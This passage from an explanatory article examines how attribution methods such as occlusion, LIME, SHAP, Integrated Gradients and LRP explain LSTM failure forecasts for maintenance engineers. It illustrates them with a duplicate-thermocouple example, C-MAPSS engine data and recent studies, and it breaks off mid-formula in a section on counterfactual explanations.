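# Explaining neural failure forecasts to maintenance engineers: what the explanations can and cannot say

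## The alert, the network behind it and the engineer's decision

Predictive maintenance means servicing a machine when its measured condition calls for it. Sensors on an engine, a pump or a train record temperatures, pressures and vibrations, and a program uses those records to estimate when the machine will fail. In much recent work, the program is a recurrent network, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary. When the predicted failure is within a set time, the software sends a failure alert to a maintenance engineer.

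A network of this kind has thousands of fitted numbers or more, and none of them has a meaning an engineer could look up. Software therefore often adds an explanation to the alert, typically a ranking of sensors or a heatmap of recent readings. The explanation describes how the network reached its forecast, but the engineer has to work out what is wrong with the machine and what to do about it.

### Maintenance strategies and the two kinds of forecast

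Under reactive, or corrective, maintenance, a plant runs a machine until it breaks and then repairs it. Preventive maintenance replaces parts at fixed intervals, which planners set from the failure statistics of all similar machines. This avoids many breakdowns, but it discards parts that are still usable, and a machine that wears unusually fast can still fail before the next replacement. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim of predictive maintenance as establishing the condition of each machine and servicing it at the right moment.

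According to *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (2025), total cost falls and availability rises as a plant moves from reactive toward predictive maintenance. This can hold only if the forecasts are good enough to act on. A false alert leads to an unnecessary inspection or the replacement of a sound part, and a forecast that comes too late leaves the plant roughly where reactive maintenance would have.

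Engineers in this field also distinguish between anomalies, faults and failures. An anomaly is any significant departure from normal operation. A fault is a departure beyond what the equipment's specification permits, and a failure is a fault that permanently ends the machine's function. So a failure alert is about a future event, although the underlying fault may already exist.

The forecast comes in two forms. One is the remaining useful life (RUL), which Chaoub, Cerisara and colleagues (2021), in *Learning representations with end-to-end models for improved remaining useful life prognostic*, define as the time from now until the equipment no longer performs its intended function. It can be measured in hours, days or operating cycles; for an aircraft engine, a cycle is roughly a flight. The other is a yes-or-no forecast of failure within a fixed time. Pashami and colleagues cite work on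 the air systems of city buses that used three months. To train such a model, developers label all readings from the last three months before a failure as faulty and readings from failure-free periods as healthy.

An RUL forecast becomes an alert once somebody sets a limit, such as 30 cycles. The horizon forecast is less informative because it gives the same "yes" for a bus that will fail on Thursday and one that will fail in eleven weeks.

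Both are hard to check. Identical machines under similar conditions wear out at different times, and an engineer can find out whether an RUL forecast was right only by waiting for the machine to reach the end of its life. An engineer who replaces the part because of the alert never learns when it would have failed.

### How a recurrent network turns a window into one number

The usual recurrent network in this field is the LSTM (long short-term memory). Its input is a window, the recent readings used for one forecast, arranged as a table with a row for each cycle and a column for each sensor. With 30 cycles and 14 sensors, the table holds 420 numbers. Developers first rescale them so that a pressure in the hundreds does not outweigh a ratio near one.

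The LSTM processes the table one row at a time. It carries two lists of numbers from each row to the next, a cell state that serves as its longer memory and a hidden state that it also passes to the layers above. Three gates control how these lists are updated. Each is a small layer that computes fractions between 0 and 1 from the current row and the previous hidden state.

The forget gate multiplies the old cell state, so that a fraction near 1 keeps an entry and a fraction near 0 wipes it. The input gate scales a set of new candidate values before the network adds them to the memory. The output gate sets how much of the updated memory shows in the new hidden state. In symbols, with $f$, $i$ and $o$ for the three gates, $g$ for the candidate values and $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication:

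$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$

$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$

If a temperature rises slowly over 30 cycles, an entry of the cell state can add up the small increases, provided its forget gate stays close to 1. No one programs the entry to do this. The behaviour has to develop during training, and it may not.

After the last row, one or more ordinary layers reduce the hidden state to a single number, the RUL forecast. Chaoub and colleagues also put ordinary layers before the LSTM, so that it works on combinations of sensor readings instead of raw ones. For a horizon forecast, the last layer outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the system sends the alert when the score passes a threshold.

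During training, the network makes forecasts for machines whose failure dates are known, and the training algorithm measures the error and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. This repeats many thousands of times. *Remaining Useful Life Prediction for Aircraft Engines using LSTM* (2024) describes this loop, and no step in it refers to a physical cause. The weights come to fit whatever in the readings correlates with a short remaining life. Pashami and colleagues give the example of a factory where all the faults happened to occur in winter. A model trained on that year's data may rely on the outdoor temperature and miss the same failure in summer.

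The network also reduces 420 numbers to one. A worn compressor and a worn fan can both produce a forecast of 40 cycles, so an engineer cannot tell from the forecast alone which part is worn.

### C-MAPSS and the cap at 125 cycles

Complete histories of machines running to failure are scarce, because operators try not to let that happen and tend to keep the data to themselves when it does. Most research on RUL forecasts therefore uses C-MAPSS, a set of simulated turbofan engine histories that NASA has distributed since 2008. The simulator models an engine in the class of 90,000 pounds of thrust. NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* divides the engines into four subsets:

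| Subset | Operating conditions | What wears | Training engines | Test engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | one (sea level) | high-pressure compressor | 100 | 100 |
| FD002 | six | high-pressure compressor | 260 | 259 |
| FD003 | one (sea level) | high-pressure compressor, fan | 100 | 100 |
| FD004 | six | high-pressure compressor, fan | 248 | 249 |

*Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset*, a 2014 survey by Ramasso and Saxena, gives the last two figures for FD004 in the opposite order. Each record has three operating settings and 21 sensor readings per cycle. Seven of those sensors never change in FD001, which leaves the 14 useful ones. The training histories run to failure, but the test histories stop earlier, and the task is to forecast how many cycles were left.

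*Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, the paper that introduced the method, describes the damage in these engines as an exponentially growing loss of flow and efficiency in one of their modules. This loss represents an unspecified fault, so the data do not show whether a blade cracked or a seal leaked. A researcher can check whether an explanation identifies the right module, the compressor or the fan, but not whether it identifies the right fault within it. The easiest subset, FD001, is also the most popular. Of the 40 publications that Ramasso and Saxena analysed, 22 used it and only two used FD003, where an explanation would have to distinguish two kinds of wear.

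Most people who train networks on C-MAPSS change the target first. In place of the true RUL, the network learns to forecast

target = min(true RUL, 125).

An engine that fails at cycle 200 has 180 cycles left at cycle 20, but its target is 125. The target stays at 125 until cycle 75, then drops by one per cycle to zero. It is capped because early readings contain little information about wear, so an engine with 180 cycles left and one with 140 look much the same. *CruiseBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a later version of the simulated data, traces capping back to work by Heimes in 2008. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026) calls 125 the convention of most deep-learning papers on C-MAPSS since Li and colleagues in 2018. A data loader from Nixtla, which publishes forecasting tools, also clips RUL at 125 by default.

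The number is a convention rather than a property of engines, and *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* (2026) uses 130 on FD001. *A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics* (2023) raises the more serious objection that engines last for different lengths of time, so a single cap is bound to be wrong for many of them. It instead sets each engine's cap at the RUL the engine had when its fault began. This is possible because the simulator records that moment, which an operator of real engines would usually have to guess.

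Engineers should read a forecast of 125 cycles from such a network as "125 or more". Capping can also inflate published accuracy figures. When researchers cap the test targets too, as in *Collaborative System Failure Prognostics via Federated Longitudinal-Survival Modeling* (2026), a forecast of 125 for an engine with 190 cycles left counts as exactly right.

### What the engineer has to settle

An engineer who receives a forecast of 40 cycles still has most of the work to do. Pashami and colleagues divide diagnosis into fault detection, fault isolation and fault identification. They say maintenance staff need explanations to pin down the fault, foresee its consequences, plan the repair and learn why the fault arose. Together, these steps and reasons give five questions that follow an alert.

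- Is the alert right? This is the business of fault detection, which establishes whether a departure from normal is a fault at all. An unusual load or a hot day can produce strange readings in a sound machine.
- Which component is affected? Fault isolation locates the fault. Different faults can have similar symptoms, and a crew that gets this wrong replaces a healthy part, pays for it and then sees the machine fail anyway.
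- How urgent is it? Fault identification estimates how severe the fault is, for instance the size of a crack, and how it changes over time. Urgency also depends on the RUL, on possible damage to neighbouring parts and on lost production.
- What should the crew do? They may repair the part, replace it, or run the machine gently until the next planned stop. For a wind turbine the answer depends on spare parts, transport, available staff and whether the weather will let anyone climb the tower.
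- Why did it happen? The cause may be misuse, a weak design or a manufacturing setting. The answer often does more for the next machine than for this one.

A remaining useful life (RUL) forecast helps the engineer judge how urgent the work is, but by itself it helps with little else. The engineer may also have good grounds to disagree with the network. People most want to check a model when its recommendation conflicts with expert judgement or carries a large cost, such as shutting down a production line. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) points out that these are the cases in which an opaque model is hardest to validate.

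Elsewhere in the same company, a manager wants to know the cost of the downtime, and a lawyer wants to know who is liable if the failure hurts someone. Pashami and colleagues suggest that a maintenance engineer needs an explanation tied to the technical drawings of the installation. They argue that the value of a predictive maintenance system depends much less on the accuracy of its alerts than on whether people take relevant action in response. Theirs is a position paper and doesn't measure this, and accuracy surely sets a limit, because no explanation can make a system useful if most of its alerts are false.

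### What researchers have offered so far

A local explanation accounts for a single forecast, such as this morning's alert on one engine, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across all its inputs. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a network after training. A readable model, such as a small decision tree, is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. Faithfulness is how well an explanation describes what the network computed, and plausibility is how right it looks to an expert. A heatmap that highlights the compressor temperature on an engine with a worn compressor is plausible, but only tests on the network can show whether it is also faithful.

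*Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Cummins, Sommers and colleagues, 2024), a survey that shares its title with the position paper, is the best overview of the field's first decade. The team searched four databases in June 2023, got 6,932 hits and kept 102 papers. They excluded 34 that mentioned an explanation method but never showed an explanation. SHAP, which divides a forecast among the inputs as a set of scores, was the most used method, appearing in 18 of the papers. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one forecast, appeared in 12.

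One of the LIME papers, by Protopapadakis and Kalfas, used C-MAPSS. Late in an engine's life, LIME picked out inputs that matched the physical fault. It did much worse on stretches without a fault, which fits the reasoning behind the cap that early readings contain little information about the later failure.

Cummins and colleagues also found that few papers stated who their explanations were for. In practice, the rest were explaining the model to the person who built it. One exception was a study of water pumps by Upasane and colleagues, in which 80 per cent of respondents agreed that they trusted the system. That result does not show whether they would make better repairs.

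SHAP is popular, but Pashami and colleagues say that feature-importance scores, such as SHAP's, meet none of the decision needs they list. This is probably too strong, because such scores can at least help to narrow a search when there are written fault reports to check them against. Cummins and colleagues describe a system for gas compressors, by Steurtewagen and colleagues, that used SHAP to find the readings behind a detected fault and then checked them against the fault reports, which supplied the diagnosis.

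Newer reviews differ only slightly. Maged, Haridy and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in fault detection and diagnosis*, still rank SHAP and feature importance highest, with LIME now in limited use, partly because it scales poorly. They cover diagnosis rather than RUL, so the two rankings are not strictly comparable. Human involvement now has its own literature. *Human-in-the-Loop XAI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) reviews 63 journal articles from 2019 to early 2025 on systems that involve people, and still urges designers to fit explanations to maintenance staff's workflow and cognitive needs.

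Researchers also haven't agreed on how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. *Shedding Light on Explainable AI* (2026), a review of 163 studies on railways, bridges and other transport infrastructure, finds no standard measures and reports that researchers often rely on experts' subjective feedback. Favorable feedback is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but a plausible explanation may not be faithful to the model.

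## Attribution: scoring sensors and moments

SHAP and LIME, the two most common explanation methods in predictive maintenance, both produce attributions, which are scores for how much a sensor reading contributed to one forecast. A window of 30 cycles and 14 sensors has 420 readings, so it can have up to 420 scores. Software draws these as a heatmap or adds them up by sensor to rank the sensors. For an RUL forecast, a negative score means the reading lowered the forecast, bringing the predicted failure closer.

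Attribution methods measure how much a reading contributed to a forecast by comparing it with a reference input, a set of readings that stands for "normal" or "absent". Methods make this comparison differently, so two of them can give the same window different scores without either being wrong.

Suppose an engine has duplicate thermocouples, A and B, mounted at the same spot. The network forecasts 125 cycles if neither reads hot and 85 if at least one does. Both now read hot, so the forecast is 85. How much of the 40-cycle drop comes from A?

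### Occlusion

In occlusion, software replaces one reading with its reference value, runs the network again and records the difference:

$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$

Here $f(x)$ is the forecast for the actual window and $f(x_{-i})$ is the forecast with reading $i$ replaced. If the software replaces A's reading with a normal one, B still reads hot and the forecast stays at 85. A's score is therefore 85 − 85 = 0, and B's score is 0 for the same reason. The drop appears only if the software replaces both readings at once, which gives a score of 85 − 125 = −40.

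The two zeros are the right answer for an engineer who suspects that thermocouple A is broken, because the network would have forecast 85 cycles even if A had read normal. They look wrong in a ranking, though, because no other sensor lowered the forecast. Occlusion also takes little compute. Scoring all 420 readings one by one takes 421 runs of the network, and scoring the 14 sensors as whole columns takes 15.

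### LIME

Occlusion changes one reading at a time. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), changes many at once. It makes thousands of copies of the window, each with a random selection of readings replaced, and runs the network on all of them. It then fits a simple linear model to the forecasts, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the scores. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

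$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$, with $\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which readings it kept, and $D$ is its distance from the original. The term $\Omega$ penalises complexity, usually by limiting how many readings may have a score at all. The width $\sigma$ sets how far from the original window a copy can be and still count.

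LIME measures the slope of the forecast in a neighbourhood whose width somebody has to choose, and the choice greatly affects the thermocouples' scores. Suppose LIME tries all four combinations of hot and normal, and each replaced reading multiplies a copy's weight by $r$. Least squares then gives each thermocouple a score of $-40r/(1+r)$. If distant copies count as much as near ones ($r = 1$), the score is −20. If each replacement cuts the weight to a quarter, it is −8. As $r$ shrinks toward zero, the score approaches 0, which is the score occlusion gives.

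Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation where the network is strongly non-linear even close to the window. Computing time depends on the number of copies and the speed of the network. With 5,000 copies, explaining a forecast from 1,000 decision trees took them under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining each prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. The random copies also differ from run to run, so two runs on the same alert can rank the sensors differently. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this variation as a source of uncertainty in the explanation.

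### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the readings are the players and the forecast is the payoff. The calculation starts from the reference window, replaces its values with the actual readings one at a time, and measures how much the forecast changes at each step. A reading's Shapley value is the change in the forecast when that reading replaces its reference value, averaged over all possible orders.

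With two thermocouples there are only two orders. If A comes first, the forecast falls from 125 to 85, so A gets −40, and B then changes nothing. If B comes first, B gets −40 and A gets 0. Each averages −20. For $M$ readings the formula is

$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$

where $S$ runs over every set of readings that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the forecast when the readings in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the readings in $S$ come before $i$.

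Occlusion gives 0 and 0, Shapley values give −20 and −20, and both are correct. Occlusion measures how the forecast would change if one thermocouple alone had read normal. It would not change, because the other thermocouple's reading would have been enough to keep it low. Shapley values divide the whole 40-cycle drop among the sensors, and two interchangeable sensors must get equal shares. An engineer checking for a bad sensor needs occlusion, and one who wants to know which readings contributed to the low forecast needs Shapley values. The −20 does *not* mean that a normal reading from A would have raised the forecast by 20 cycles.

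Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values and LIME under one roof and named the result SHAP. They observed that several attribution methods share the same additive form: a base value plus one score per input. Within that form, they proved that only Shapley values have three properties:

- Local accuracy: the base value and the scores add up to the forecast. Here 125 − 20 − 20 = 85. LIME's scores of −8 and −8 cover only 16 of the 40 cycles.
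- Missingness: an input that is absent to begin with gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much in every combination, its score does not fall.

Kernel SHAP is LIME's regression with different weights. A copy that keeps $s$ of the $M$ readings gets the weight $(M-1)\,/\,\big[\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)\big]$. The weight is infinite for the copy with every reading replaced and for the untouched original, so the fitted model must give exactly 125 for the first and 85 for the second. The proof is solid, but it applies only after someone has decided what the players are and what "absent" means, and it doesn't help with either decision.

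Exact Shapley values require a forecast for every combination of players. That means 16,384 forecasts for 14 sensors, and a 127-digit number of forecasts for 420 separate readings. Practical software therefore samples combinations or takes a shortcut such as Deep SHAP, which computes scores for small parts of the network and passes them backward through the layers.

### Integrated Gradients

We can also compute a neural network's gradients, the rates at which the forecast changes as each reading changes slightly. Training depends on them, so every network library can compute them quickly. But a single gradient makes a poor attribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, although the input accounts for the whole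 output.

Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves the window in a straight line from the reference $x'$ to the actual readings $x$ and accumulates the gradients along the way:

$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the same total as Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations were enough to get within 5 per cent of this total, however many inputs there are, though a translation system built on LSTMs needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the sum and compute more gradients if it is off.

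The thermocouple model's output jumps from 125 to 85, so it has no useful gradient. A smoother version would be 125 − 40 × max(A, B), with readings scaled from 0 for normal to 1 for hot. Suppose A reads 1.0 and B reads 0.9. Integrated Gradients gives A the entire −40 and B nothing, because A is higher all along the straight line from normal to the current readings. A calibration error of 0.1 could therefore decide which duplicate gets all the credit on the heatmap. Shapley values give A −22 and B −18, and occlusion gives A −4 and B 0.

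Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same disagreement, using a minimum instead of a maximum, and call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". They separately object that Shapley values mix actual and reference inputs, which produces combinations unlike anything in the training data. They also argue that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and supply new sets of assumptions that only integrated gradients satisfies. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), curved paths may lose the equal treatment of interchangeable inputs but keep all the other properties.

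### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the forecast and hands it backward through the network, one layer at a time. Each neuron passes its share, its "relevance", to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each supplied:

$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$

Here $x_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer. Razzaq and Zhao (2025), in *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, apply this rule and two variants to a network that contains an LSTM and forecasts the RUL of bearings. One variant adds a small constant to the denominator to keep the result from becoming very large when the denominator is close to zero.

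An LSTM needs an extra rule because its gates multiply signals instead of adding them. The usual rule assigns all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. Suppose an entry of the cell state is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.0, where 0.9 and 0.5 are the gate values, 2.0 is the old memory and 0.4 is the new candidate value. If the entry holds a relevance of 10 cycles, 9 go to the old memory and 1 goes to the candidate. The candidate's share moves on to the current readings and the previous hidden state. The old memory's share goes back one cycle and is divided again in the same way, as *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) describes.

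*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) justifies the rule on the grounds that gates control the flow of information but are not information themselves. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) cites earlier evidence that LRP works badly on LSTMs when gates receive a share of the relevance. However, if a pressure spike matters only because it closes the forget gate and wipes the memory, the rule gives the spike no credit for that effect.

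LRP needs the least computation of these methods, with one forward and one backward pass. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that treating each gate as a constant and multiplying gradients by inputs applies the gate rule without special code.

LRP distributes the full forecast of 85 cycles, whereas Shapley values and Integrated Gradients distribute the 40-cycle drop from the reference. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) points out that constant terms inside the network may absorb part of the 85. Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks that give identical outputs for every input but get different LRP scores. So an operator who retrained a network could in principle get the same forecasts with a different heatmap.

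### Choosing the reference input

Suppose the reference for the two thermocouples is last week's readings from the same engine, when both were already hot. The forecast is 85 for both the reference and the current readings, so there is no difference to divide between the sensors. Each thermocouple's Shapley value, which was −20 with a healthy reference, is now 0, although neither the network nor the current readings have changed. The values now show what has changed since last week rather than how this engine differs from a healthy one.

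Many tools use zero as the reference, but its meaning depends on how developers rescaled the data. Under one common scaling, zero is a sensor's average over the training set, and under another it is the lowest recorded value. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) notes that Integrated Gradients multiplies by the distance from the reference, so readings near zero can never stand out when the reference is zero. Under the first scaling, a sensor stuck at its average would score near zero even if a healthy engine at that load should read much higher. The paper also says that a reference suitable for all inputs may not always exist. In C-MAPSS subsets with six operating conditions, an average over all six may not match any of them.

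Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference for which the network's output is near zero. This suits a yes-or-no alert, where an output near zero means no failure is coming. In an RUL forecast, however, it would mean the reference machine is about to fail, and the scores would explain why the machine being assessed is still running. A healthy machine is the better reference for RUL forecasts.

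SHAP adds a choice about how to fill in missing readings. Lundberg and Lee average the forecast over a missing reading's likely values, given the readings that are present. This average is hard to estimate, so much of the software assumes that sensors vary independently and fills in each value without regard to the others. With duplicate thermocouples A and B, that creates windows in which A is hot and B is cold, which may never have occurred in the training data. Respecting the correlation removes these impossible windows, but it can give credit to a sensor the network ignores. If the network uses only A, a hot B still implies a hot A, so B gets half the credit for a forecast it cannot influence.

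### Grouping cycles, and TimeSHAP

The choice of players affects the scores just as much. If the two thermocouples form one player, occlusion and Shapley values both give it −40. Grouping also matters across cycles. When a temperature rises slowly over 30 cycles, replacing one cycle may change the forecast by almost nothing, while replacing the whole column changes it a lot.

Recurrent networks make this choice harder to avoid. Earlier cycles influence the forecast through the hidden state, so an explainer that alters only the latest row will miss their effect. *TimeSHAP* (2020) extends Kernel SHAP to the whole sequence. It scores sensors (whole columns), time steps (whole rows) or individual cells, and replaces the parts it leaves out with average values.

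Long sequences would make this unaffordable, so *TimeSHAP* first lumps the old events together. It splits the sequence into a recent block and an old block and treats them as two players. The old block's Shapley value takes only four forecasts:

$\phi_{old} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(old) - v(\varnothing) + v(all) - v(recent)\big]$

The split starts at the newest event and moves back until the old block's score falls below a set tolerance. Everything older is treated as a single player. If only the last 8 of 30 cycles matter, this leaves 9 players and 512 combinations instead of about a billion. *TimeSHAP* reports that the pruning sharply reduces both computation and the variance of the scores. The engineer can't see the timing of events within the old block, so a fault that began there shows up as one small score with no starting point.

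A monitoring system usually makes a new forecast every cycle. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024), a study of intensive-care patients, adapts *TimeSHAP* to explain every intermediate forecast as well as the last one.

### Three methods from 2026

*TimeSHAP* still splits up patterns that involve several sensors over the same period. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, January 2026) groups sensors that are statistically dependent, then divides each group's history wherever its distribution shifts. Each player is one group during one segment, such as two related temperatures over the last six cycles.

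This reduced a window of 896 cells of readings from an electricity transformer to about 24 players on average. An explanation took 0.47 seconds at the largest sampling budget, compared with 2.00 seconds for *TimeSHAP*. On synthetic data with known answers, the method's overlap with the true pattern was 0.403, where 1 is perfect, and the next-best method reached 0.324. Kim and Park acknowledge that they built those patterns out of groups and segments, which may favour their method.

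*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, October 2026) tested *GroupSegment-SHAP* on data with one signal planted around time step 9 and another around time step 17. *GroupSegment-SHAP* placed them at 13.0 and 11.5, because its groups could not separate the two sensors. It also took 64 seconds, mostly on the grouping, while *TempShap* took half a second. The runtime is a less serious problem than the misplaced signals, because Kim and Park compute their sensor groups once and reuse them for every explanation, so daily use would be faster than this test suggests.

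Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, take a different route, published in August. They slide the window forward one step at a time, record the network's internal state $Z$ at each position, and measure how far it moves:

$m_\tau = \lVert Z_{\tau+1} - Z_\tau \rVert$

The score for a past moment is the sum of these movements, each weighted by $e^{-a/s_h}$, where $a$ is the movement's age and $s_h$ is larger for forecasts further ahead. Computing the scores on one transformer dataset took about 2 seconds, compared with 20 for *TimeSHAP* and 52 for Integrated Gradients. Li and colleagues also report that their method did well when they replaced the highlighted moments, though Integrated Gradients did better on one of four datasets.

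*NVExplain* scores moments but not yet sensors, so it could show an engineer when to look but not where. Li and colleagues treat the smoothness of the maps as a sign of readability, but the age weights produce some of that smoothness regardless of what the network does. $m_\tau$ also does not involve the forecast, so a large internal change counts even if the forecast barely moved.

*TempShap* again uses the finest possible players, one for each sensor at each time step. Its payoff is the negative squared error of the forecast, $v(S) = -(Y - \hat{Y}_S)^2$, where $Y$ is the actual outcome and $\hat{Y}_S$ is the forecast with only the readings in $S$ present. A positive score means that a reading made the forecast more accurate. This is useful for reviewing old forecasts, but it cannot explain a live alert, because nobody knows $Y$ until the machine has failed. Zhao and colleagues also tried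 using the forecast itself as the payoff, which would work for live alerts, and the average timing of the scores moved by at most 0.3 time steps.

To limit the number of forecasts, *TempShap* restores the cells in a random order and then in the reverse order, and averages over several such pairs. Each pass through a 420-cell window takes 421 forecasts, so the 32 pairs that Zhao and colleagues use for their time profiles would take about 27,000.

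Their redundancy experiment is a noisy version of the duplicate thermocouples. Two sensors carry equally noisy copies of the signal that drives the target, and six others carry only noise. Zhao and colleagues measured how much accuracy the network loses without either copy, and what share of that loss each method credits to the pair:

| Correlation between the copies | *TempShap* | Occlusion, one cell at a time |
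|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 104% ± 8 | 50% ± 3 |
| 0.80 | 109% ± 10 | 42% ± 8 |
| 0.20 | 72% ± 47 | 84% ± 32 |

When the copies are nearly identical, occlusion loses about half the credit, whereas with the thermocouples it loses all of it. A network that averages the two copies would produce this figure. Removing one copy removes half the signal, which produces a quarter of the full squared error, so the two sensors together receive 50 per cent. The thermocouple network needs only one hot reading, so occlusion gives its sensors no credit. At a correlation of 0.20, the spread is too wide to distinguish the two methods.

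Zhao and colleagues then repeated the experiment with whole sensors as the players. The pair's share rose to 347 ± 124 per cent, and the split between the copies became uneven. Shapley values guarantee only the total over all players, so the other sensors' scores offset the excess. They suggest that the excess arises partly because removing a sensor's entire history while its twin stays in place gives the network very unrealistic input. Both calculations are exact or nearly so, and the threefold difference between them comes from how the readings are grouped. *TempShap* also ranked cells better than occlusion in most deletion tests, but that advantage disappeared when the gaps were filled with more realistic values.

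### LIME and SHAP on failing hard disks

Amato, Ferraro and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Assessment of eXplainable AI Tools in Predicting Hard Disk Drive*, applied both popular methods to an LSTM trained on Backblaze's hard-disk records. Disks log their own condition, including temperature, hours of operation and read errors. The network puts each disk into one of four classes: Good, Very Fair, Warning or Alert. The paper describes this task as estimating RUL, although the network does not forecast a number of days. Overall accuracy was 98.45 per cent, but about a quarter of the network's Alerts were wrong.

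The team calculated SHAP values using an explainer designed for deep networks, with 4,000 background samples. Hours of operation had the highest average importance across correctly classified disks, followed by temperature, seek errors and spin-up time. Temperature became more important as disks deteriorated. LIME's version for recurrent networks scores each attribute at each time step, so its list for one failing disk included the temperature six steps back and the hours of operation 13 steps back.

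In the most practical result, the network wrongly classed a disk as Alert, and SHAP and LIME both attributed the error mainly to temperature and hours of operation. A technician could then check whether the disk was merely old or in a warm rack before replacing it. The two methods agreed less well in general. SHAP ranks hours of operation first overall, but in a separate table of average scores, LIME scores spin-up time highest and hours of operation lowest.

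Amato and colleagues also compared the two methods on three measures:

| Measure | What it checks | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | the same disk gets the same explanation each time | 0% | 100% |
| Stability | similar disks get similar explanations | 95.5% | 85.5% |
| Separability | different disks get different explanations | 100% | 100% |

Amato and colleagues conclude that SHAP outperforms LIME, which is generous given that SHAP did better on one measure, worse on another and tied on the third. LIME scored zero on identity because it uses random copies, as they acknowledge. Fixing the random seed would make LIME produce the same scores every time without making them any more accurate. Even a method that always returned the same wrong ranking for a disk would pass the identity test, since none of the three measures checks the scores against what the LSTM computed.

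## Counterfactuals, similar cases and models built to be readable

A SHAP or LIME ranking can point an engineer to the compressor temperature, but it does not show how much lower the temperature would have had to be to prevent the alert, how long similar engines lasted, or which component is worn.

Other kinds of explanation address these gaps. A counterfactual explanation shows a small change in the readings that would have changed the forecast, which helps an engineer judge whether the alert is right. Histories of similar machines that ran to failure show how long those machines lasted, which helps the engineer judge how urgent the alert is. Developers can also build a readable model, such as a network that identifies the worn components before forecasting the RUL. The list of worn components helps a crew decide which one to inspect.

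### Searching for a counterfactual

In the smoother thermocouple example, the network forecasts 125 − 40 × max(A, B) cycles, which is 85 with A at 1.0 and B at 0.9. For a forecast of 95, the higher reading would have to be 0.75, so A would need to fall by 0.25 and B by 0.15. For a forecast of 89, A would need to fall to 0.9 and B could stay the same. These amounts are useful to an engineer who knows the sensors. If the alert limit is 90 cycles and each thermocouple can be off by 0.2, measurement error alone could have caused the alert.

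Developers usually find such changes by searching for the window $c$ that minimises

$\text{loss}\big(f(c),\,y\big) + \lambda\, d(x, c)$

where $x$ is the actual window, $y$ is the forecast they want and $d$ measures how far apart two windows are. The first term pushes the forecast toward $y$, the second keeps the change small, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. An engineer seldom needs one exact forecast, so *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting* (2023) uses a lower and an upper bound instead. Its search follows the network's gradients and ignores any part of the forecast that is already within the bounds.

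Nothing in the formula keeps the new readings realistic. The cheapest change might be a temperature spike in a single cycle that no engine could produce. According to *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026), a counterfactual for a time series has to preserve trends, continuity and recurring patterns. Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues (2026), in *SurvCF(t)*, build similar requirements into a search for maintenance data. They minimise

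$\lambda_1\big[R^* - \hat{R}(x+\eta)\big]_+ + \lambda_2\lVert\eta\rVert + \lambda_3\lVert D\eta\rVert + \lambda_4\big[m(x+\eta) - m(x)\big]_+$

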